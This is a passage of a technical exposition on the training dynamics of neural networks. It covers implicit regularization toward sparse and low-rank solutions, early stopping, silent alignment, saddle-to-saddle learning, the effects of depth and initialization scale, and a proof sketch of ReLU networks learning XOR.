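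In simulations by Vaškevičius and colleagues, the diagonal network avoided this cost once the true coefficients were more than about twice the largest spurious correlation, ν. Its error then came close to that of a least-squares fit using only the coordinates that mattered. The factor of two arises because noise can lower the growth rate of a true coefficient by up to ν and raise that of an irrelevant one to ν. The smallest true coefficient, w_min, is therefore sure to grow faster than the irrelevant ones only if w_min − ν > ν. With 10,000 coordinates, 500 examples and σ = 1, this requires true coefficients above roughly 0.4. The researchers trained the network with a version of gradient descent that raises the step size for small coordinates, saved 200 models along the way, and picked one using a separate validation set. They gave the lasso an advantage by trying 200 values of λ and choosing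 the best by comparison with the true coefficients.

They also noted that the lasso tends to fit all coordinates at once while gradient descent fits them one at a time. Berthier (2025), in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path*, traced the difference to averaging. For a very small start on whitened data, a coefficient stays at zero until a time t₁ at which the threshold λ has dropped to w*, and then jumps to w*. Its average over the whole run up to time t is

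w*(1 − t₁/t) = w* − λ

which is the lasso's answer. The lasso therefore corresponds to the average of the network's path. Berthier proves that this also holds for correlated inputs in the limit of small α, with no assumption about where the data come from, as long as each lasso coefficient divided by λ moves in only one direction as λ falls. Of 1,000 small random problems, 76% met the condition. In the others that Berthier plots, the averaged network was still within 4% of the lasso's minimum.

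Someone still has to decide when to stop training. *High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Implicit Regularization* (2019) also combines a product of weights with early stopping for noisy data. A separate validation set is the usual way to choose the stopping time, but the gradient also gives some information about it. In *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) study a network that starts with some nonzero coefficients from an earlier task and the rest near zero. For Gaussian inputs, enough examples and a strong enough signal, they prove that training recovers every missing true coordinate before it adds any new false one, even when the targets contain errors. Their stopping rule uses the gradient and an upper bound on how many coordinates the starting model has wrong. If the earlier task left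 no false coordinates, the stopped network has exactly the right set of coordinates.

### What happens without stopping

On whitened data, a network eventually learns every spurious coefficient if training never stops. When there are fewer examples than coordinates, many solutions fit the data perfectly, and training has to end at one of them.

To find out which one, write Gᵢ for the correlation gᵢ between coordinate i and the remaining error, added up over the whole run. The equation for w = u² − v² then has the solution

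wᵢ = 2α² sinh(4Gᵢ)

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which is nearly a straight line close to zero and grows exponentially further out. For wᵢ to reach a size near 1, Gᵢ has to reach about ½ ln(1/α). The correlations gᵢ all go to zero as the network fits the data, so each Gᵢ settles at some final value. Coordinates whose total falls short stay near zero however long training continues.

Woodworth and colleagues proved that the end point is the perfect fit with the smallest value of

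Q_α(w) = Σᵢ α² q(wᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

When α is large, z is small and q(z) ≈ z²/4, so training picks the fit with the smallest sum of squares, that is, the smallest ℓ2 norm. When α is small, z is large and q(z) ≈ |z|(ln|z| − 1). The logarithm is then nearly the same for every coefficient of ordinary size, so training picks the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, the ℓ1 norm. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues had already proved the small-α limit for w = u² in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017).

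A problem with one equation and two unknowns is enough to see the transition. Suppose the only example requires 2w₁ + w₂ = 2. The fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm is (0.8, 0.4), and the fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm is (1, 0), which is sparse. Solving for the end point of training gives:

| α | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 |
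| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 0.001 |

If only r of the d coordinates matter, the ℓ1 solution needs on the order of r log d examples to predict well, while the ℓ2 solution needs a number proportional to d. When Woodworth and colleagues trained diagonal networks on such data, the error on new examples fell as α decreased. When the number of examples was close to the minimum for the ℓ1 solution, α had to be extremely small, but a few more examples allowed a much larger α. They suggest using the largest α that still generalises, because training stays near the saddle at zero for longer when α is smaller.

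The relative sizes of the starting weights also stop mattering as α shrinks. If different coordinates start at different multiples of α, training from a large start selects the solution that minimises a weighted ℓ2 norm, whereas a small start leads to the same minimum-ℓ1 solution whatever the multiples are.

### How slowly the ℓ1 limit arrives

Dividing Q_α by a constant does not change which fit minimises it, so we can write the small-α behaviour as

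Q_α(w) / ln(1/α²) = ‖w‖₁ + O(1/ln(1/α²))

where ‖w‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm. The correction shrinks only with the logarithm of α, so to halve it we must square α. The ℓ1 norm charges the same price per unit for every coefficient, but Q_α gives a discount to small ones. At α = 10⁻³, a coefficient of 0.01 costs 36% less per unit than a coefficient of 1. At α = 10⁻⁶ the discount is 17%, and at α = 10⁻¹² it is still 8%. The discount makes it attractive to spread a little weight over many irrelevant coordinates.

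The first guarantees were correspondingly weak. Woodworth and colleagues proved that an exponentially small α brings the ℓ1 norm of the solution within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum. For 1,000 coordinates, a minimum of 3.5 and ε = 0.1, their condition requires α below e^(−2857), which is too small to store in double precision. They also showed that for Q_α to behave like the ℓ1 norm on all vectors, α must be smaller than d raised to a negative power of order 1/ε. This requirement covers the worst case over all vectors, and a given dataset may allow a much larger α.

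*Implicit regularization in AI meets generalized hardness of approximation in optimization* (2023) gives sharper results on how close gradient flow comes to the minimiser as α shrinks, and Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, found the exact rate. For two-layer diagonal networks, the distance to the ℓ1 solution is proportional to

(α²)^(1−ϱ)

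where ϱ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the data. To find it, consider every change to the coefficients that leaves the fit perfect. Each such change adds some weight outside the ℓ1 solution's nonzero coordinates, and may reduce the total inside. ϱ is the largest possible reduction per unit of added weight. If it is close to 1, some alternative fit has almost the same ℓ1 norm, and training has trouble telling the two apart.

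In the equation 2w₁ + w₂ = 2, adding one unit to w₂ lets w₁ fall by half a unit, so ϱ = ½ and the error is proportional to α, as in the table. If the equation is instead w₁ + 0.9w₂ = 1, ϱ is 0.9. The ℓ1 solution is still (1, 0), but training from α = 0.001 ends at about (0.81, 0.21). The second coefficient drops to 0.01 only when α is around 10⁻¹⁰.

Errors in the targets push ϱ towards 1. Matt and Stöger generated problems with 300 coefficients, five of them nonzero, and 60 examples. Without errors, the distance to the ℓ1 solution fell quickly as α shrank. With errors, ϱ was close to 1 and the distance fell slowly. They attribute this to the ℓ1 solution having many more than five nonzero coefficients, because it has to fit the errors too. At an error level of 3%, a two-layer network starting with α² = 10⁻⁷ still estimated the true coefficients less accurately than the ℓ1 solution did, while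 networks with three or more layers matched its accuracy from larger starts. Common variations on gradient descent, such as SGD with large steps, act as if α were smaller.

Two-layer networks therefore depend on early stopping when the data are noisy, since even the perfect ℓ1 limit would contain coefficients that fit the noise. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) reports experiments in which two-layer diagonal networks, trained from several different initialisations and stopped at a given training error, had about the same coefficient error as regression with the matching Q penalty added explicitly. Stopping later corresponded to a weaker penalty.

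### Low-rank matrices

The same mechanism recovers low-rank matrices, which are sums of a few column-times-row products, with eigenvalues in place of coefficients. Suppose we write a symmetric matrix as W = UUᵀ and train U from a small start to match a limited number of linear measurements of an unknown matrix. The eigenvalues of W then grow multiplicatively, and they follow logistic curves when the measurements cover every entry. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that, as the start shrinks to zero, the solution approaches the perfect fit with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values, the matrix version of the ℓ1 norm). They proved this for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that their product does not depend on their order. *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations* (Li, Ma and Zhang, 2017)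 proved recovery of a d × d matrix of rank r from about dr² random measurements, up to logarithmic factors, under a matrix version of restricted isometry. For a well-conditioned matrix, the squared error is at most of order α√d from about log(d/α)/η steps to about 1/(η√(dα)). For d = 100 and α = 10⁻¹⁰, that is roughly from 28/η to 10,000/η, so without noise the exact stopping time matters little. The paper also extended the result to a layer of quadratic neurons, where each input x supplies the measurement matrix xxᵀ. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) disproved the general conjecture with a counterexample in which gradient flow from a vanishing start does not minimise the nuclear norm. It showed that, under some assumptions, gradient flow instead follows a greedy procedure, which fits the best rank-one matrix it can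 find and raises the rank by one whenever the fit is not good enough.

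## How long does each direction take to grow?

Training that raises the rank one step at a time gives a loss curve with long flat stretches and short drops. When the initial weights are small, most of the training time goes into the flat stretches, whose length depends on the size of the initial weights, the strength of the signal and the number of layers. The weights still change during these stretches. They first turn towards the signal, and only later become large enough to affect the output.

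### Turning before growing

Take again the linear neuron f(x) = a(w·x) with the three-signal target, whose correlation vector u = E[y x] has length Γ ≈ 2.3. Let a and the length of w both start at α. While the output is small, the part of w along u grows like α·sinh(Γt), and the part perpendicular to u stays at about α. Their ratio is sinh(Γt), which doesn't depend on α. At t = 1.15 the ratio is 7, so w points within about 8° of u.

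The strength of the output is a times the part of w along u, which at that moment is only about 50α². It has to reach 2.3 to fit the target, and that takes longer from a smaller start:

| α | Time when w is within 8° of u | Fall in loss by then | Time when the output is half grown | Time it takes to go from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.15 | 0.4% | 2.5 | 0.96 |
| 0.001 | 1.15 | 0.004% | 3.5 | 0.96 |
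| 10⁻⁶ | 1.15 | 0.000000004% | 6.5 | 0.96 |

Both a and w grow like e^(Γt), so reducing α tenfold adds ln(10)/Γ ≈ 1.0 to the time before the output becomes visible. It does not change how long w takes to turn or how long the output takes to rise once visible.

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan named the early phase silent alignment in 2022, when they analysed it in linear networks. It is easy to miss if you track only the loss. In the last row of the table, the neuron's direction has settled within the first fifth of the waiting time, when the loss has changed by less than one part in ten billion.

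### The strongest correlation first

A linear network with one output has a single direction to learn, while one with several outputs has several, which grow at different speeds. The network computes f(x) = UVᵀx, where V holds the incoming weights and U the outgoing ones. Let M = E[y xᵀ] be the matrix of correlations between each output and each input. M is a weighted sum of pairs, each made of one input direction and one output direction, and the weight of each pair is its singular value σ.

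For example, take two outputs and two independent inputs of variance one:

y₁ = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂
y₂ = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂

Here M has singular value 2 for the sum x₁ + x₂, which raises both outputs, and singular value 1 for the difference x₁ − x₂, which raises one output and lowers the other.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the training of such networks in 2014 for weights that already line up with these pairs at the start. The pairs then do not interact, and the learned strength w of each one follows

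dw/dt = 2w(σ − w)

This is the logistic equation again. The factor was 4 for w = u² because the same weight appears twice in the product, whereas here the two weights are separate. If both strengths start at 10⁻⁶, the sum is half learned at t = 3.6 and the difference at t = 6.9. Between about t = 4.2 and t = 5.8, the network predicts x₁ + x₂ for both outputs, and the loss, which falls from 2.5 to 0 over training, stays near 0.5.

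### A random start in high dimension

In practice, starting weights are not aligned with the singular vectors of M. In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) derive the full course of training from a random start for a network with many directions to learn at once. They assume that the inputs are whitened and that the input dimension d, the output dimension and the hidden width m all go to infinity in fixed proportion, with m smaller than d. A fixed fraction of the singular values of M are nonzero and bounded away from zero. U starts at zero, and V starts at √(2ρ) times a random matrix with orthonormal columns, so ρ plays the role of α².

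The equations have an exact solution, which Fukumizu found in 1998 for a slightly different start. If we stack U on top of V and call the result W, gradient flow becomes

dW/dt = AW − ½WWᵀW

where A is built from M and has eigenvalues very close to +σ and −σ for each singular value. The term AW is power iteration in continuous time, and the cubic term stops each direction once it has reached its proper size.

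In the first phase the cubic term is negligible. Martin and colleagues show that the prediction UVᵀ, divided by ρ, then tends to a limit that does not depend on ρ as ρ shrinks. The singular directions of the prediction at a given time are therefore the same for every small enough ρ, while its singular values are of size ρ and the loss barely changes. The leading k directions approach those of M with a squared error that shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2(σₖ − σₖ₊₁)t), because the k-th direction outgrows the next one at a rate equal to the gap between their singular values. When the singular values are close together, the guarantee weakens to 1/t.

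In the second phase the strengths become visible. A direction with singular value σ grows like ρe^(2σt). At time t = s·log(1/ρ) this equals ρ^(1 − 2σs), which vanishes for small ρ if σ is below 1/(2s) and becomes large if σ is above it. So at time s·log(1/ρ) the network has learned the singular values above

1/(2s)

and none of the others. At s = 0.25 it has everything above 2, at s = 0.5 everything above 1, and at s = 1 everything above 0.5. The remaining loss, apart from whatever no linear network could fit, is half the sum of the squares of the singular values it has yet to learn.

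The researchers checked this by running gradient descent for several values of ρ, with d = 500, 375 hidden neurons, 275 nonzero singular values, a step size of 0.001 and ten repetitions. The alignment error curves for different ρ overlapped when plotted against t, but the loss curves overlapped only when plotted against t/log(1/ρ). In small networks, with d = 24, the loss fell in steps, one for each singular value. As d grows, these steps merge into a threshold that moves smoothly down the spectrum.

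The sharpness of that threshold depends on the logarithm of ρ. At time t, the singular values that are between 10% and 90% learned span a range of roughly 2.2/t. When the threshold is at 1, that range is about 0.25 wide for ρ = 10⁻⁸ and about 0.05 wide for ρ = 10⁻⁴⁰, the value the researchers used to display the moving threshold. Practical networks don't start that close to zero, so their threshold is blurred.

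When the network has more neurons than M has nonzero singular values, the extra directions in V keep their initial squared length of exactly 2ρ throughout training. The simulation above has 100 of these extra directions. They end up in signal-free input directions, which have no correlation with any output, and which of these they occupy depends on the random initialisation.

M is computed from the training sample, so its singular values mix signal with sampling noise, and the analysis covers only the fit to the training data. Learning the directions with the largest singular values first helps on new examples when the signal stands out above the noise. Martin and colleagues expect the silent phase to occur even without whitening, since the input covariance drops out of the equations when the weights are near zero. The order of learning is less certain, because with correlated inputs it may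 depend on the path training takes.

### Waiting near saddles

When the two-output network predicts x₁ + x₂ for everything and its weights for the difference x₁ − x₂ are exactly zero, the gradient is zero. The loss would fall if those weights grew, so this point is a saddle. Jacot and colleagues conjectured that deep linear networks starting from very small weights move from saddle to saddle, with a higher rank at each one. Theorists call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

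The wait before a direction's jump increases with log(1/α) because the direction grows by a constant factor per unit of time and must multiply its size by about 1/α before it matters. The length of the jump doesn't depend on α, because the direction is already a fair fraction of its final size when the jump begins and has only a constant factor left to grow. For singular values 2, 1 and 0.5 and ρ = 10⁻⁶, the rule puts the arrivals at t = 3.5, 6.9 and 13.8, and the directions take 1.1, 2.2 and 4.4 units of time to go from 10% to 90% of their final size. With ρ = 10⁻¹², the arrivals come at 6.9, 13.8 and 27.6, but the jumps last just as long. As the initialisation shrinks towards zero, the fraction of training time taken up by the jumps also goes to zero.

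The third direction starts growing before the second one finishes. On whitened data, all the directions grow from t = 0, each at its own rate. When inputs are correlated, learning one direction changes the error that drives the others, so their growth rates change partway through training.

*Alternating Gradient Flows*, in which Kunin and colleagues defined a neuron's utility, gives a method for tracking this growth. It divides the neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are still near zero, and active ones, which together produce the output. Each dormant neuron turns towards the direction most correlated with the remaining error and grows at a rate set by its utility. When one reaches a size of order 1, it becomes active, and the active neurons then jointly minimise the loss while the dormant ones stay fixed. The new error defines new utilities, and the procedure repeats from the sizes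 and directions the dormant neurons had reached.

In a diagonal linear network, the method needs only the accumulated correlation Gᵢ from the previous section. With two separate weights per coordinate, Gᵢ has to reach about ln(1/α), twice the earlier figure. If the target is y = x₁ and another input x₂ has correlation 0.5 with x₁, then G₁ rises at rate 1, and G₂ is only half as large when G₁ reaches ln(1/α). Once the network has fitted x₁, there is no error left, so G₂ stops rising. With α = 0.001, the coefficient of x₂ ends up below 0.001.

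Pesme and Flammarion worked out the full sequence of saddles and jump times for diagonal networks as α goes to zero. Kunin and colleagues prove that their method, alternating gradient flows, gives the same sequence. For two-layer networks in general, nobody has yet proved that alternating gradient flows and true gradient flow converge to each other. The evidence comes from simulations and from agreement with previously solved special cases.

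Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (*Sequential Group Composition*, 2026) apply the method to a harder task, in which a two-layer network receives k operations and outputs their combined effect. The simplest case is adding k numbers on a clock. Another example is combining rotations and reflections of a triangle. They prove that the network learns the components of the task one at a time. For the clock, the utility of a frequency is proportional to its strength to the power k + 1, so a frequency twice as strong as another has 8 times the utility when the network adds two numbers and 64 times when it adds five. The proof assumes that neurons keep their direction after they become active, which the researchers observed in their experiments.

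### Adding layers

Two-layer networks are a special case, since with more layers the logarithm disappears. Write a coefficient as the product of L separate weights that all equal u, so that w = u^L, and let w* be its target. Gradient flow gives

du/dt = u^(L−1)(w* − w)

and therefore

dw/dt = L·w^(2−2/L)·(w* − w)

For L = 2 the exponent is 1 and this is the logistic equation. For L = 3 it is 4/3, and it approaches 2 as L increases, so the growth of a tiny coefficient gets slower and slower. While w is small the equation for u is simply du/dt = w*u^(L−1). For L above 2, the time that u takes to grow from α to some fixed size b is

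t = (α^(−(L−2)) − b^(−(L−2))) / ((L−2)w*)

The term with b soon becomes negligible, so the escape time scales like α^(−(L−2))/w*. For w* = 1, a coefficient reaches half its final value at these times:

| α | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 9.1 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 99 | 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 999 | 500,000 |

This comparison is slightly unfair to the deeper networks, because their output starts closer to zero for the same α. If the coefficient always starts at 10⁻⁶, the times are 6.9, 99 and 500. The duration of the jump hardly changes. With three layers, the coefficient takes 2.0 units of time to go from 10% to 90%, after a wait of about 100 or 1,000 units, depending on its starting value.

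Depth also widens the gap between strong and weak directions. Suppose one target coefficient is 1, another is 0.5, and all weights start at 0.001. By the time the stronger direction escapes, the weaker direction's weights have grown about thirtyfold, to 0.03, in a two-layer network, but have only doubled, to 0.002, in a three-layer network.

This is why Li and colleagues found a wider stopping window in deeper networks. The table extends the previous section's example, a true coefficient of 0.5 against a spurious one of 0.1, to three layers, using the equation for L separate weights:

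| Starting coefficient | Layers | Window opens | Window closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 15 | 47 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 | 200 | 956 |
| 10⁻³ | 2 | 8.4 | 12 |
| 10⁻³ | 3 | 20 | 55 |

With an initialisation scale of 10⁻³, the window for stopping training closes at 1.4 times its opening time in the two-layer network and at 2.8 times in the three-layer network. The third layer slows training but makes the exact stopping time less important.

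Li and colleagues' theorem requires starting weights of at most (ε/(d+1))^(4/L), where ε is the accuracy we want, along with other conditions. For 1,000 coordinates and ε = 0.1, this allows weights of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ with three layers, 10⁻⁴ with four and 0.01 with eight. They conclude that depth makes a usable start easier to find. But the starting coefficient, which is the product of the weights, is 10⁻¹⁶ in all three cases, so in this example depth only allows each weight to be larger. The theorem also caps the step size at a small multiple of the starting coefficient. This would make training extremely slow, so we can infer little from the theorem about how people would train such a network in practice.

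When starting weights are random rather than equal, a deeper network learns directions in order of signal strength less reliably. Doubling a direction's starting weights brings its escape forward by only ln(2)/w* in a two-layer network, but halves its escape time in a three-layer network. A direction with half the signal of another can therefore escape first in a three-layer network if its weights start a little more than twice as large. In the two-layer network with α = 0.001, they would have to start about thirty times as large.

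The speed of silent alignment can also depend on a neuron's size. Kunin and colleagues show that a neuron of size r, whose utility is a polynomial of lowest degree κ in its weights, turns at a speed proportional to r^(κ−2). For κ = 2 the speed does not depend on r. For κ = 3, a neuron of size 0.001 turns a thousand times more slowly than one of size 1, so turning and growing both take a time of order 1/α. Atanasov and colleagues had already seen in simulations of deeper linear networks with a single output that alignment and growth no longer ran on separate time-scales, although the weights still aligned before they grew.

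### Deep nonlinear networks

For smooth activations such as tanh, Rawal and DeWeese prove that what matters is the number of small layers. They start the first r layers at a small scale ε and leave the rest at ordinary size. With Γ again the length of E[y x], the escape time is of order

- 1/Γ for r = 1
- log(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2
- ε^(−(r−2))/Γ for r of 3 or more

Layers initialised at ordinary size do not weaken the signal, so they change only the constant factor in the growth time. In a ten-layer network with two small layers, growth therefore takes a time of order log(1/ε), where ε is the initial scale of the small layers. If all ten layers start at ε = 0.1, it takes a time of order 10⁸.

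In linear networks, gradient flow preserves the balance between layers, which makes all the small layers grow together. The proof extends this argument to tanh networks, where the balance drifts. The drift depends on z·tanh′(z) − tanh(z), which is about −⅔z³ for a small input z, so it is too weak to upset the balance before the network escapes.

Rawal and DeWeese trained networks with one to six small layers. For each r, they fixed the unknown constant from the runs with the smallest ε, and their predictions for the other runs agreed closely with the measured times. They then calculated Γ directly from training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. A single constant from one MNIST setting was enough to predict escape times for both datasets across several targets and starting scales. The predictions were also accurate under ordinary gradient descent and SGD.

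Features that partly cancel make Γ smaller and the wait longer. If a target consists of two equally strong tanh features and the inputs are independent with equal variance, Γ is proportional to the length of the sum of the two feature directions. Increasing the angle between them from 90° to 150° reduces that length from 1.41 to 0.52, so the wait is 2.7 times as long, although each feature is as strong as before. The theory covers only the first escape and doesn't predict when the network learns the nonlinear parts of the features.

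A ReLU network has no such linear approximation at zero. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* instead uses the fact that, near zero, multiplying all the weights by a constant c multiplies the change in the loss by c^L. On this simplified loss, there are escape directions along which the weights lengthen without turning. Each has a speed s that measures how steeply the loss falls along it. If θ is the list of all the weights, then along an escape direction its length |θ| grows like e^(2st) for two layers. For more layers,

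|θ(t)|^(2−L) = |θ(0)|^(2−L) − (L−2)L·s·t

so the wait again scales like α^(−(L−2)). The same paper proves that the speed of the fastest escape direction never decreases as layers are added. In that direction the deeper layers are close to rank one: in layer ℓ, the largest singular value exceeds the others by a factor that grows like ℓ^(1/4). The early layers need not be so simple, and the paper gives a small dataset for which the first layer of the fastest escape direction has rank two.

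### Components of the target

A two-layer network can learn as slowly as a deep one when the target is more complicated. Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, replace the network with a toy model in which each polynomial term of the target has one output weight b and one input weight aᵢ for each coordinate in the term. For a linear target, the model multiplies two weights, and the learning time grows like ln(1/a₀), where a₀ is the starting input weight. For a product of two coordinates or a squared coordinate, it multiplies three weights, and the time grows like 1/a₀. By the same calculation, a target of degree k ≥ 2 takes a time of order a₀^(−(k−1)), like a linear chain of k + 1 small layers.

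The model predicts that, other things being equal, the network learns a squared coordinate √2 times as fast as a product of two different coordinates. Turnbull and colleagues found this in real two-layer networks with a smooth activation, whose loss curves roughly followed the model's. They did not derive the model from the networks through controlled approximations, and they call the agreement surprising. The agreement gets worse when individual neurons specialise strongly, because the model does not represent individual neurons.

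Gerbelot and Mourrat give proofs in *Singular Perturbations and Hierarchical Learning in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, but for a different small quantity, the ratio ε of the input layer's training speed to the output layer's. They study an infinitely wide network in the limit as ε goes to zero, with starting output weights of ordinary size. The network learns y = φ(u*·x) from Gaussian inputs, where u* is a hidden direction and φ an unknown function. The function φ splits into a constant part, a linear part, a quadratic part and so on. Berthier, Montanari and Zhou had conjectured that the network learns these parts in turn, each on its own time-scale.

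Gerbelot and Mourrat prove this for the constant part, which takes a time of order ε·log(1/ε), and for the linear part, which takes about

√ε·log(1/ε) / (4σ₁φ₁)

where σ₁ and φ₁ are the linear coefficients of the activation and of φ. The linear formula follows from the same reasoning as for a product of two weights. Each neuron's output weight a and its overlap s with the hidden direction feed each other, at rates σ₁φ₁/ε and σ₁φ₁, so both grow at the geometric mean of the two rates, σ₁φ₁/√ε. The overlap stays about √ε times as large as the output weight, so their product reaches order 1 when a has grown by a factor of ε^(−1/4). The logarithm of that factor divided by the rate is the formula above. With ε = 10⁻⁸ and both coefficients equal to 1, the linear part arrives at about t = 0.0005.

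The quadratic part begins to move at times of order ε^(1/4), which is 0.01 in the same example. Earlier calculations left out the constant and linear parts at this stage because the network had already learned them. Gerbelot and Mourrat prove that these parts still affect the dynamics, because the neurons must keep fitting them while learning the quadratic part. In their simulations, a small fraction of the neurons grew very large to fit the quadratic part, and the rest rearranged to preserve the earlier fit. No one has yet proved how long the network takes to finish learning the quadratic part.

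## Does the argument hold for a whole ReLU network?

Most of the growth rates so far are for linear or smooth neurons trained on the population loss. A standard network uses ReLU neurons, trains both layers together and learns only from samples. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) proves that training such a network from a small random start brings the loss near zero for one target, the product of two input coordinates.

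### The XOR task

Each input has d coordinates, and each coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The target is y = −x₁x₂, the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two coordinates. These two coordinates put every example in one of four clusters. The clusters at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have label +1, and those at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have label −1. The other d − 2 coordinates don't affect the label. As with the target x₁x₂, E[y x] = 0.

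The network averages p ReLU neurons without biases:

f(x) = (1/p) Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x)

Each wⱼ starts as a random vector of length θ, and each aⱼ starts at +θ or −θ with equal probability, so θ is the initialisation scale. The loss is the logistic loss 2 ln(1 + e^(−y f)), which is small when y f is large and positive. Near f = 0 it is approximately a constant minus y f, so early training increases E[y f], as it does with squared error.

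Write μ₁ = (1, −1, 0, …, 0) and μ₂ = (1, 1, 0, …, 0). These are the eigenvectors of E[y x xᵀ] that made a quadratic neuron learn x₁x₂. A neuron with a positive output weight helps if it responds to the clusters at ±μ₁, and a neuron with a negative output weight helps if it responds to those at ±μ₂. Glasgow splits each neuron's incoming weights accordingly:

- w_sig is the part along the helpful direction (μ₁ if a is positive, μ₂ if a is negative).
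- w_opp is the part along the other of the two directions.
- w_perp is the part on the d − 2 irrelevant coordinates.

### One gradient step near zero

While the output is close to zero, the incoming weights of a neuron follow

dw/dt = a E[y · 1(w·x > 0) · x]

where 1(w·x > 0) equals 1 if the neuron is active on x and 0 if it is not. This on–off factor is the slope of the ReLU, which jumps at zero.

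Glasgow uses a symmetry to handle the jump in the ReLU's derivative. The proof splits each input into x = z + ξ, where z holds the first two coordinates and ξ the rest, and pairs it with −z + ξ. The two inputs are equally likely, and they have the same label because flipping the signs of both x₁ and x₂ leaves their product unchanged.

If |w·ξ| is larger than |w·z|, the irrelevant coordinates determine whether the neuron is active, so it is active on both examples or on neither. If it is active on both, one example pushes the first two weights by a·y·z and the other by −a·y·z, and these cancel.

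If |w·z| is larger, the neuron is active on only one of the two examples, the one for which w·z is positive, so nothing cancels that example's contribution to the gradient.

Averaging over all pairs gives the movement of the first two weights, w₁:₂:

dw₁:₂/dt = (a/2) E[y · sign(w·z) · z · P(|w·ξ| < |w·z|)]

The product w·ξ adds up many small random terms, so it is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation |w_perp|. As long as |w·z| is much smaller than that, the probability is about √(2/π)·|w·z|/|w|. Since sign(w·z)·|w·z| is just w·z, the jump disappears from the average:

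dw₁:₂/dt ≈ a/(√(2π)|w|) · E[y z zᵀ] w₁:₂

This is power iteration on the matrix that governs the quadratic neuron. The irrelevant coordinates act as random noise on the neuron's input, and averaging over that noise smooths out the kink. The matrix multiplies μ₁ by +1 and μ₂ by −1, so for either sign of a

dw_sig/dt ≈ r·w_sig,  dw_opp/dt ≈ −r·w_opp,  r = |a|/(√(2π)|w|)

Gradient flow keeps |a| equal to |w| if they start equal, which makes r about 0.40. The rate depends on the ratio of the two layers' weights, not on θ. A neuron turns faster when its output weight is larger, which fits Kunin and colleagues' finding that ReLU neurons aligned with the target when their output weights started larger.

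Glasgow analyses w_perp by pairing z + ξ with z − ξ. The clusters with label +1 and those with label −1 then change the length of w_perp in opposite directions, and the changes cancel except on examples where |w·ξ| lies between √2|w_opp| and √2|w_sig|. At the start, such examples make up a fraction of order 1/√d of the data, and w·ξ is tiny on them. The relative change in |w_perp| is therefore of order 1/d per unit of time.

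### Why about log(d) time is enough

As with the quadratic neuron, a random start gives w_sig only about 1/√d of the neuron's length. With d = 10,000, w_sig starts near 0.01θ, and the first two coordinates determine whether the neuron is active on only about 1% of examples. But w_sig grows exponentially, so the factor of √d it needs to match w_perp takes ln(√d)/0.40 ≈ 1.25 ln(d) units of time, or 1.25 ln(d)/η steps. Multiplying d by 100 adds about 5.8 units of time.

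The approximation for the probability fails once w_sig is as large as w_perp, but we can still solve the equations numerically. This is the result for one neuron with d = 10,000, exact gradients and an output that stays close to zero, with all lengths in units of θ:

| Time | w_sig | w_opp | w_perp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 5.8 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 0.84 | 0.0001 | 0.82 |
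| 13 | 1.8 | below 0.0001 | 0.3 |

In real training, minibatch noise and the other neurons disturb w_opp, so it does not shrink this cleanly. Glasgow proves only that w_opp stays small compared with θ.

The other neurons matter because the output is never exactly zero. They change the error on each example, and a general bound limits the resulting change in a neuron's gradient to about |a|θ². That is too large to ignore, because the push on w_sig is only about |a|/√d, and θ in the theorem shrinks much more slowly than 1/√d. The symmetry helps again, because the other neurons change the error by nearly the same amount on z + ξ and on −z + ξ, so most of the disturbance cancels. The remainder is θ² times the push, up to logarithmic factors. This step of the proof needs a small initialisation, since with θ near 1 the disturbance could be as large as the push.

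The argument doesn't hold for every neuron, because some start with almost no weight along the helpful direction and the remaining disturbance can outweigh their signal. Glasgow follows the "strong" neurons, whose w_sig starts at θ/√d or more. After on the order of log(d)/η steps, for each of the four clusters, at least a tenth of all neurons point towards it with a w_sig longer than θ by a power of log(d), while the mean square of the remaining weights is at most 4θ². A Gaussian estimate puts the share above θ/√d nearer 8% per cluster. Lowering the threshold to 0.84θ/√d gives a tenth, and the argument does not depend on the exact share. Nearly all of the steps are needed to grow w_sig to the size of w_perp, and outgrowing w_perp takes only about log(log(d))/η more.

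### The signal-heavy phase

Once the output is no longer small, the neurons stop evolving independently. Glasgow then relies on a condition that training preserves from step to step. A network is signal-heavy if it has a set S of neurons such that

- in every neuron of S, w_opp and w_perp are much shorter than w_sig;
- the neurons outside S have a mean squared length far below the smallest margin.

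The margin of a cluster is the value of y f that the neurons in S produce at its centre. In such a network, the output on x is almost the same as on z alone, so all examples in a cluster have about the same error.

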